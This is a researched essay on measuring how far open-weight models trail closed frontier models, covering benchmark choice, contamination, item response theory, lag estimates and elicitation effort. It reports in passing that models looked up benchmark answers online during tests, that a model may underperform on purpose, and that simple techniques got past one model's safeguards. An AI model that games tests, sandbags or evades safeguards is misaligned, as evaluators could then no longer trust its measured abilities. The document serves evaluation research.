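On June 16, 2026, another Chinese company, Z.ai, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and made a more explicit parity claim. Z.ai described the model's coding capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. A week later, Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic capabilities of models like Opus 4.8, but left out the qualification about tokens. The US government was then still debating how to release two new Anthropic models, so the claim could have affected a decision.

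CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated July 8, quotes the developer's claims alongside CAISI's own findings. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker on that benchmark than even Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.3% to Opus 4.8's 87.1%. Like V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 did better in mathematics and on GPQA-Diamond, and it beat Opus 4.8 on three of those four tests.

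CAISI gave Z.ai the benefit of the doubt in several ways. It ran the mathematics tests with a prompt Z.ai recommended, used a compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For the closed models, it switched off the outer filters that block dangerous requests, because refusals would have lowered those models' scores.

Z.ai published no results on hacking benchmarks, which would have been the most important part of its account for a competitor clause. Its statement about coding was not direct evidence of hacking ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark that OpenAI also used on Astra, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%.

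Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and came to much the same conclusion. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 in simulated attacks on whole networks. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, rated GLM-5.2 higher, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. That is still a weaker claim than "between Opus 4.7 and 4.8".

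### How accurate scores produce a misleading claim

False scores don't seem to be the main problem. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the GPQA-Diamond scores published for eight developers' models with its own runs, and all the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For example, DeepSeek had reported 71.5% for its earlier R1 model, and Epoch measured 71.7%. Six of the seven companies that had published their own scores reported slightly higher figures than Epoch measured, but the average excess across the seven was only about one point. The check covers a single benchmark and one model per developer, with a margin of two or three points either way, so it can't rule out slight inflation. But it makes wholesale invention unlikely, at least on a test that outsiders can easily repeat.

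A much larger distortion can come from the choice of tests. CodeSOTA's *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?* examines 47 benchmarks that leading developers cite. For 33 of them, all the questions and answers are public, and only 13 are held out, private or based on live results. A developer that follows common practice will therefore report mostly public tests, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Developers also write their own tests. DeepSeek created 30 office tasks in Chinese, and human judges rated V4 Pro's work at least as good as that of Opus 4.6 in 63% of comparisons. This result may be accurate and useful to someone choosing a model for office work in Chinese, but it has little bearing on whether the model can carry out a cyberattack.

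A parity claim also depends on which competitors the developer includes. DeepSeek's table omits Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were both out by the time V4 Pro appeared. *Model Drop*, a newsletter article on the release, found that V4 Pro trailed both on every recent benchmark they shared, by as much as 15 points. DeepSeek may have run its comparisons before the newer models were available, but the table was already out of date when it was published. DeepSeek also left GPT-5.4 out of its tests on very long documents, because OpenAI's service had failed to answer many of its queries.

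Test data left in the training material (contamination) and tuning to popular tests can raise scores even when a developer reports them accurately. If a developer trains its model heavily on problems that resemble a well-known benchmark, the score will rise faster than the model's ability at other work, even if no test question has leaked. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. It attributes the difference to some mixture of contamination and tuning.

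This kind of evidence also has weaknesses. To keep their questions private, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. According to the same analysis, OpenAI has had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI's questions have passed through developers' services during testing. Both could inflate the scores of closed models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself. But it queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services, so it exposed its held-out questions to outside services when testing the American models but not the Chinese ones. Nobody has shown that a developer took advantage of such access.

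Contamination also can't explain the whole pattern in CAISI's results. V4 Pro did worst on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. The model may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions. Nine benchmarks are too few to reliably separate that explanation from tuning. Under either explanation, a high exam score overstates what the model can do in an attack, so the distinction hardly matters for a competitor clause.

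Models can also find the answers during a test. In a review of its own evaluations, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge with a solution it found online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. It found no such cases among the DeepSeek models it checked. A score that includes these solutions measures search as well as hacking, although a real attacker could search the web too.

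Two testers can run the same benchmark under different conditions. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. These differences wouldn't change the ranking if they affected every model equally, but here they may not have. Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points lower in CAISI's tests than in DeepSeek's table, while V4 Pro scored about 7 points lower, which turned a virtual tie into a 5-point gap. Some of that gap could be chance, since V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. DeepSeek also used its own scaffold, which may have suited its model better.

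A few words in a prompt can matter just as much. CAISI found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt Z.ai recommends, enough to reorder models that are within a few points of each other. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviews 22 documents that developers have published about their models, about 476,000 words including supporting material. It finds that developers often test different things, and that even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or reasoning settings. A careful reader of two such documents may therefore still be unable to tell which model is better.

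### Objections to CAISI's verdict

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the V4 Pro evaluation in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They argue that the large overall gap comes from only three of the nine benchmarks, and that all three are open to question. V4 Pro attempted only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, and CAISI estimated the rest. PortBench is private, so nobody else can inspect it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

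The hacking test, the abstract reasoning test and PortBench do matter a great deal. Together they account for about half of V4 Pro's overall result, because CAISI gives equal weight to each of its five subjects, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each in this evaluation. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six tests. But those six would be a poor basis for a verdict on parity, because GPT-5.4 mini came within 6 points of Opus 4.6 on all of them and beat it on one. On that evidence, GPT-5.4 mini could also be considered nearly level with Opus 4.6, although it was 14 points behind in hacking and 19 behind on PortBench.

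The objection to CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scoring is the easiest to answer. The scoring does give lower figures than the official method, but CAISI applied it to every model in its table, so V4 Pro's 17-point deficit doesn't come from mixing two methods. The objection to PortBench is stronger. A held-out test protects against contamination but requires everyone to trust the tester, and CAISI had not yet published the full description of PortBench it had promised. The estimated hacking score is even weaker evidence, and CAISI was still using it in July. In the British institute's separate tests, V4 Pro only matched the older Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks and fell further behind in the simulated network attack. These results support CAISI's conclusion that V4 Pro hadn't caught up with Opus 4.6, though the result on short tasks suggests a smaller gap. They also agree closely with DeepSeek's internal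 assessment of the model as an agent.

Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's simple scaffold, which gives each model basic tools and a fixed budget. Developers train their models to work inside fuller software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the models might do much better with it. They cite the conversion of Bun, a large programming toolkit, from one language to another, the kind of job that low PortBench scores suggest current models can't do. Giving every model the same simple scaffold doesn't fully answer this objection, because some models may lose more from it than others. The British institute thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models for a similar reason, and the SWE-bench figures are weak evidence of the same effect. CAISI therefore probably overstates the gap somewhat, but to erase it, a better scaffold would have to raise V4 Pro's score by at least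 14 points more than Opus 4.6's on each of the three tests.

Other critics question the overall measurement. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's picture of a widening gap between American and Chinese models with an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine doubts about the statistical method behind such figures in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. These critics dispute how far behind the open models are, but none of their figures puts them level with the best closed models. Brand and Lambert themselves disagree about the size of the gap, with Lambert believing it is larger.

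### Who gains from which answer

Z.ai had good commercial reasons to describe GLM-5.2 generously. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, was worth about $65 billion by July, and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million. A valuation so far above sales depends on investors' belief in the company's future, and a claim to be close to Anthropic's best model helps sustain that belief. This doesn't show that Z.ai said anything it thought was untrue. It chose a flattering claim from the accurate ones it could have made, as most companies would.

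In late June 2026, a developer seeking relief from its own safeguards could have supported an exaggerated view of its rival's ability by quoting Z.ai's sentence, citing the press coverage and pointing to a set of excellent mathematics scores. Z.ai was unlikely to object. CAISI corrected the claim in an assessment it completed on July 8, about three weeks after the release. If the model had been closed and outsiders could not test it properly, the claim might never have been corrected.

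Government testers have interests too. The Decoder says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has a stake in the success of American companies. Political control can also affect what the public sees. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because the department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The official favors restrictions on Chinese models and wanted the results published, so the complaint doesn't come from sympathy for DeepSeek.

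CAISI's published work doesn't look like propaganda. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and that OpenAI's models had looked up answers during tests. Its findings on hacking also broadly agree with those of the British institute, which has less reason to flatter American companies. The two bodies have since tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, together and published the results in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The former official argues that such joint assessments are harder to dismiss as protectionism.

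People who suspect CAISI of bias usually suspect it of rating Chinese models too low. If an American developer cited a Chinese model as grounds for relief, a rating that was too low would keep the developer's safeguards in place and result in some unnecessary caution. But a tester that favored American industry would then have a reason to rate the model too high, because a high rating would save an American company money. CAISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 when no developer had publicly made such a claim, so its results are probably less exposed to that pressure than an assessment done at a developer's request.

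## What does it mean to say a model is some months behind, and does that settle the matter?

CAISI's critics mostly accepted that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models, but disagreed about how many months behind it was. Nobody can observe such a lag directly, so a tester has to combine scores on very different tasks into one measure of ability, and then work out when an earlier model reached the same level. Reasonable choices in these two steps can halve or double the estimated lag.

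### One scale for different tests

Simply averaging the percentages wouldn't work well. Some tests are much harder than others, and testers retire the easy ones, so a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have few tests in common. CAISI instead borrows a method from the study of human exams called *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one formula:

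p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that an AI model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty.

CAISI starts with only a record of which tasks each model solved. A computer adjusts the values for all the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) together until the formula fits that record as closely as possible. A model that solves more tasks than the formula predicted gets a higher θ, and a task that fewer models solve than predicted gets a higher δ. CAISI did this in May 2026 with 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Older benchmarks stay in the calculation because they connect old models to new ones.

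Only differences between scores on the resulting scale mean anything, because adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's *odds* of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. It scored V4 Pro at 800, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260.

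Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, so that its odds are 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, which multiplies the odds by 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. Odds of 3.1 to 1 are a 76% chance. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and gives a 93% chance. The same differences look quite unlike this on harder or easier tasks:

| Task | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
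| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Middling | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 95% | 98% | over 99% |

Models that are 460 points apart differ by less than five percentage points on the easy task, which is why the nearly perfect mathematics scores were so uninformative.

The scores each have a margin of error of just under 30 points. If the errors are independent, Opus 4.6's chance on the middling task could be from about 72% to 80%. V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 with a margin of 46, is too small for us to be sure that V4 Pro is the better model.

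### Turning points into months

To calculate a lag, CAISI plots the scores of leading American models against their release dates and fits a straight line. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI then finds the date when the line reached V4 Pro's score, which was about eight months before V4 Pro's release, around the time GPT-5 came out.

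How many months behind a model is depends on how fast the models ahead of it are improving. Epoch AI's own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses whole benchmark scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply scores on it respond to ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind. The blogger scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that OpenAI's models were gaining about 14 points a year on this scale and Anthropic's about 25. An 8-point gap is therefore nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's pace, but less than four at Anthropic's.

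A straight line also assumes steady progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Redrawing the line to include such a jump changes the estimated lag for rivals, even though their own scores haven't changed.

Epoch did not use the line for its May estimate. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and it treated an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least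 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. That was above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was already five months old. On central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind at release, though under the generous test it could count as matching a newer model.

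Under the generous test, the less precisely Epoch can measure the models, the more easily the open-weight model counts as having caught up. This test may be reasonable for a researcher who doesn't want to exaggerate a gap. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards should use the stricter rule, or something stricter still, because doubt about whether a rival has caught up has to count against relaxing them.

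### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the newer estimates are for hacking. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its estimate of four to seven months in July. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking-only version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's latest model with an Anthropic model from June. scaling01 calculated a lag for Kimi K3 from the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used the same index to calculate one for GLM-5.2.

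| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best on each day | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6, from release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4, from release dates |
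| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6, or 2.9 from trend lines |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 from trend lines |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4, from release dates |

Much of the disagreement remains even when the comparisons all involve the same open-weight model. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 (March 2026) on the Artificial Analysis index, but matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on CAISI's tests overall. Its hacking results put it level with either Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or Opus 4.5 (November 2025). All of these comparisons could be correct, because they measure different things.

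The choice of benchmarks matters even more for Kimi K3, which is about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch's. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and its designers set the weights by hand. Scaling01 considers that index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was preliminary. Scaling01 computed it from a handful of benchmarks, and some of the results came from Moonshot. But only a large error in that score would close the gap between the two estimates.

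Open-weight models probably lag less in some subjects than in others, but the estimates disagree on which. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's figures show a longer lag in hacking, at six to seven months in October compared with four months overall in May, though for a different model and under a different calculation. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

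A range can also leave out the worst result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat V4 Pro in the British institute's simulated network attack, although it was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model of its time. So V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months, which is outside the institute's headline range. The institute gives less weight to its simulated networks because it has only a few of them and because a model that gets stuck may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long tasks, though either weakness would stop an attacker.

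The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are in the comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, but released it only to selected defenders of important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains why some people judged it to be about as capable as GPT-5.5. Some had tested an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, and newer, harder benchmarks later revealed a large gap. The same problems could affect any estimate in the table. Epoch's general index also leaves out models without enough public results, so if developers hold back their best models, the published lag will be too short.

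Finally, a lag keeps growing between releases. If an open-weight model is four months behind at release and nobody publishes a better one for three months, the lag grows to seven months, assuming closed models keep improving. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro measures the lag at release, while Epoch's averages it over days. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag also depends on what counts as release. Moonshot offered the model through its own service in October, four months after Anthropic's Mythos 5, but published the weights only in November. A developer claiming that anyone could run the model without safeguards would have to use the November date.

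### One ability score for many skills

CAISI's formula assumes that a model with a higher θ has a better chance than one with a lower θ on every task, whether in mathematics, biology or hacking. But V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks despite being 199 points behind. The differences were small, so some of those wins could be due to chance, but they aren't what we would expect if ability fell on a single scale.

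The formula also doesn't account for which tasks a model solved. When two models take the same test, their best-fitting abilities depend only on how many tasks each one solved (or on the weighted total, if some tasks count for more). Suppose one model solves every biology task and no hacking tasks, and a second does the reverse. If the two subjects have equal weight, the models get the same θ. A developer could correctly report that they are equally able, even though only the second could help someone attack a network.

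CAISI says it chose the one-parameter formula because it is simple and predicts well. But a formula can predict well across thousands of tasks and still be wrong about the few dozen that matter for a threshold. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the standard tools for this kind of estimate come from human testing, where many people answer relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have few models and very many tasks, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's 35 models are a very small sample by the standards of human testing, and some of them come from the same developers.

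A separate scale for each dangerous subject would help. CAISI fitted one for hacking in July, and Epoch has one too, but a hacking score still averages over different skills. UK AISI / CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's position on the hacking scale from the 41 browser-hacking tasks of ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models managed on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Yet it completed all 32 steps of the simulated corporate network attack in one of ten attempts. Someone worried about browser attacks should draw a different conclusion from these results than someone worried about poorly defended company networks, but a single hacking score doesn't show the difference.

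Developers can also deliberately weaken one skill relative to others. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. If the reduction worked, a general index will overstate how well the model writes exploits. But AISI found the same model comparable to Mythos 5 in attacks on three new simulated networks, so the reduction didn't remove its hacking ability in general. The reduction may not be permanent either, since anyone with the weights can train the model further.

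### Behind the leader and past the threshold

A lag compares one model with another, so it doesn't show whether either has reached a capability threshold, which is a fixed level. A rival can be a year behind the leading model and still be past the threshold if the leader is far past it. Even a rival that exactly matches the leader is below the threshold if the leader hasn't reached it.

A model that is months behind can still build working attacks on widely used software. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (October 2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave it security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim loaded a web page,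 the attacker could read files and steal passwords. The fixes made the task easier by revealing where the flaws were. Still, the attacks worked on real software that about 200 million people use, and they would have worked just as well if the best closed model had been two years ahead.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes a similar observation about a set of long hacking scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on them. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer, though it was still clearly weaker than the leading models.

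A lag does help estimate when a rival will cross a threshold. If the leader crossed it on a known date and the rival is a known number of months behind in the same ability, the rival should cross it about that many months later. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would meet it between January and April 2027. By this estimate, a developer that cited today's open-weight models as Critical would be doing so too early.

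The same reasoning is much weaker for biology. OpenAI began treating its models as High in July 2025, so a lag of four to eight months would have brought open-weight models to that level by March 2026. But OpenAI's decision was a precaution, and may not mark when any model reached that level. None of the lags in the table is for biology, and the British institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

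Even within one subject, the method assumes that rivals will repeat the leader's progress at the same pace. Scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level and how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. For Kimi K3, the first was about five or six months. For the second, scaling01 extended the trend for Chinese models and forecast that they would match Mythos Preview's overall ability in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. That looks too slow for hacking, at least. In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own, and the British institute's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in December. Neither result measures overall ability, so the forecast may still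 prove right about that.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its account supports its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so its comparison deserves some caution. But the Firefox attacks are independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. A weakly protected model that trails the leader may well be more useful to a criminal than the leader, and a lag in months doesn't measure how well a model is protected.

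For a competitor clause, a lag is most useful for judging how much a developer's own model would add to the danger. If GPT-5.5 solves 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, releasing GPT-5.5 without safeguards would give attackers a good deal that V4 Pro doesn't, even if both models were past the same threshold. But OpenAI's clause first requires that the rival's model be High or Critical. Whether the lag is three months or eight, someone has to establish that by testing the rival's model on the ability the threshold describes.

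## How much does the answer depend on the effort put into testing?

A test can miss an ability that a model has. If a model takes over a test network once, it has shown that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens, struggled with a broken tool or underperformed on purpose. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and how far it falls below the model's true ability depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw that ability out.

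One sound success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure is weak evidence against it unless the testers tried hard to elicit it. A success is sound if the model didn't look up the answer, the testers gave no hints that a real attacker would lack, and the scoring worked. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, says that if a claim about a model's ability leaves out how the testers elicited it, the claim is really about a testing configuration. When a developer compares its own model with a rival's, the result depends on how each model was tested.

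### Prompts and scaffolds

On simple question-and-answer tests, the wording of the prompt now matters fairly little. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and settings. That difference could be chance, since the test has only 198 questions.

The scaffold matters much more on agent tasks. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which five models answered 139 questions from GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for AI assistants. Each model tried each question three times with each of three scaffolds. The first was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting, the second split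 the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before starting.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with its worst, so a tester who used different scaffolds could have made one copy of the model look far better than another. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. The strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Part of the 28 points may come from the tools, because the simple loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, which a serious attacker would presumably switch on.

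Some evidence suggests that changing the scaffold can make little difference. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails it. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and reports that neither company's scaffold did significantly better. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about as often as chance would produce. One possible reason is that companies design these products for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's tests run unattended.

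This weakens Brand and Lambert's objection that CAISI's simple scaffold held models back, at least for the two models METR tested. Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which absolute scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed stable. A stable ranking gives some support to a claim that one model is well ahead, but it doesn't help much if two models are close or if the question is whether one of them has reached a fixed threshold.

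Some failures are unrelated to a model's skill. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Testers can find many of these failures by reading the records of failed runs, as METR's researcher did. In some of those runs, the scoring software had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

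### Token budgets

Testers usually stop a model after a set number of tokens, mainly to save money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied what testers miss by doing this. The team, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, used seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, with five runs per task in each test condition. It set limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark, and automatically summarized earlier work so that a model could keep going.

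| Benchmark | Change in budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The lower token budget in each row is roughly the most that published tests normally allow. Extra tokens added almost nothing in medicine, and little in software engineering, where the usual budgets are already large. METR likewise found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result. The gain in mathematics is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

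On 71 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, by contrast, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI had seen the same thing earlier with the security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

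AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that a tenfold increase to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% in attacks on simulated networks and required no particular expertise from the operator.

This kind of testing isn't very expensive. The institute's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. A company that wants to relax its safeguards can afford that, so it has little excuse for relying on short runs. The harder simulated networks would cost more.

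A comparison is fairer when both models get the same budget, but it can still be inaccurate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimate for one recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The gap grew from less than an hour and a half to ten hours, although the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. At the lower budget, a benchmark with few short tasks could easily miss the difference.

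The effect on a lag measured in months is harder to predict. The institute's trend line for leading models was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, so a gap of a given size would correspond to fewer months, and the lag could shorten even if the gap widened.

CAISI's hacking test of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a limit of 1 million tokens per task. CAISI weights tokens in its own way, so this limit can't be compared directly with the British totals. If the limit was too low for the hardest tasks, the test understated the abilities of all the models, and probably those of the best models most.

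It is unclear whether open-weight models gain as much from large budgets as closed ones do. All 12 models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues came from OpenAI or Anthropic. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it used completed runs to estimate how the model would have scored with less money. V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark Cybench hardly changed, though its runs already had a low spending limit and so included almost no expensive attempts. The paper rightly warns against concluding that the model can't make use of a larger budget.

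### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a particular attack in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A ten-attempt test therefore has about a 65% chance of producing at least one success, while a single-attempt test of the same model has only a 10% chance.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
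|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

The columns give the chance of seeing at least one success. A model with a 10% success rate is more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (65%) than a model with a 50% success rate is in a single attempt (50%). A tester needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the 10% model succeed.

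Success rates like these occur at the limits of what models can do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an updated version of Anthropic's Mythos solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved it before. If its true success rate is 30%, a test with only one attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time.

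McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs, to exclude lucky one-offs. This rule is sensible for tracking progress but poor for ruling out a danger, because a model with a 10% success rate would pass only about 8% of the time.

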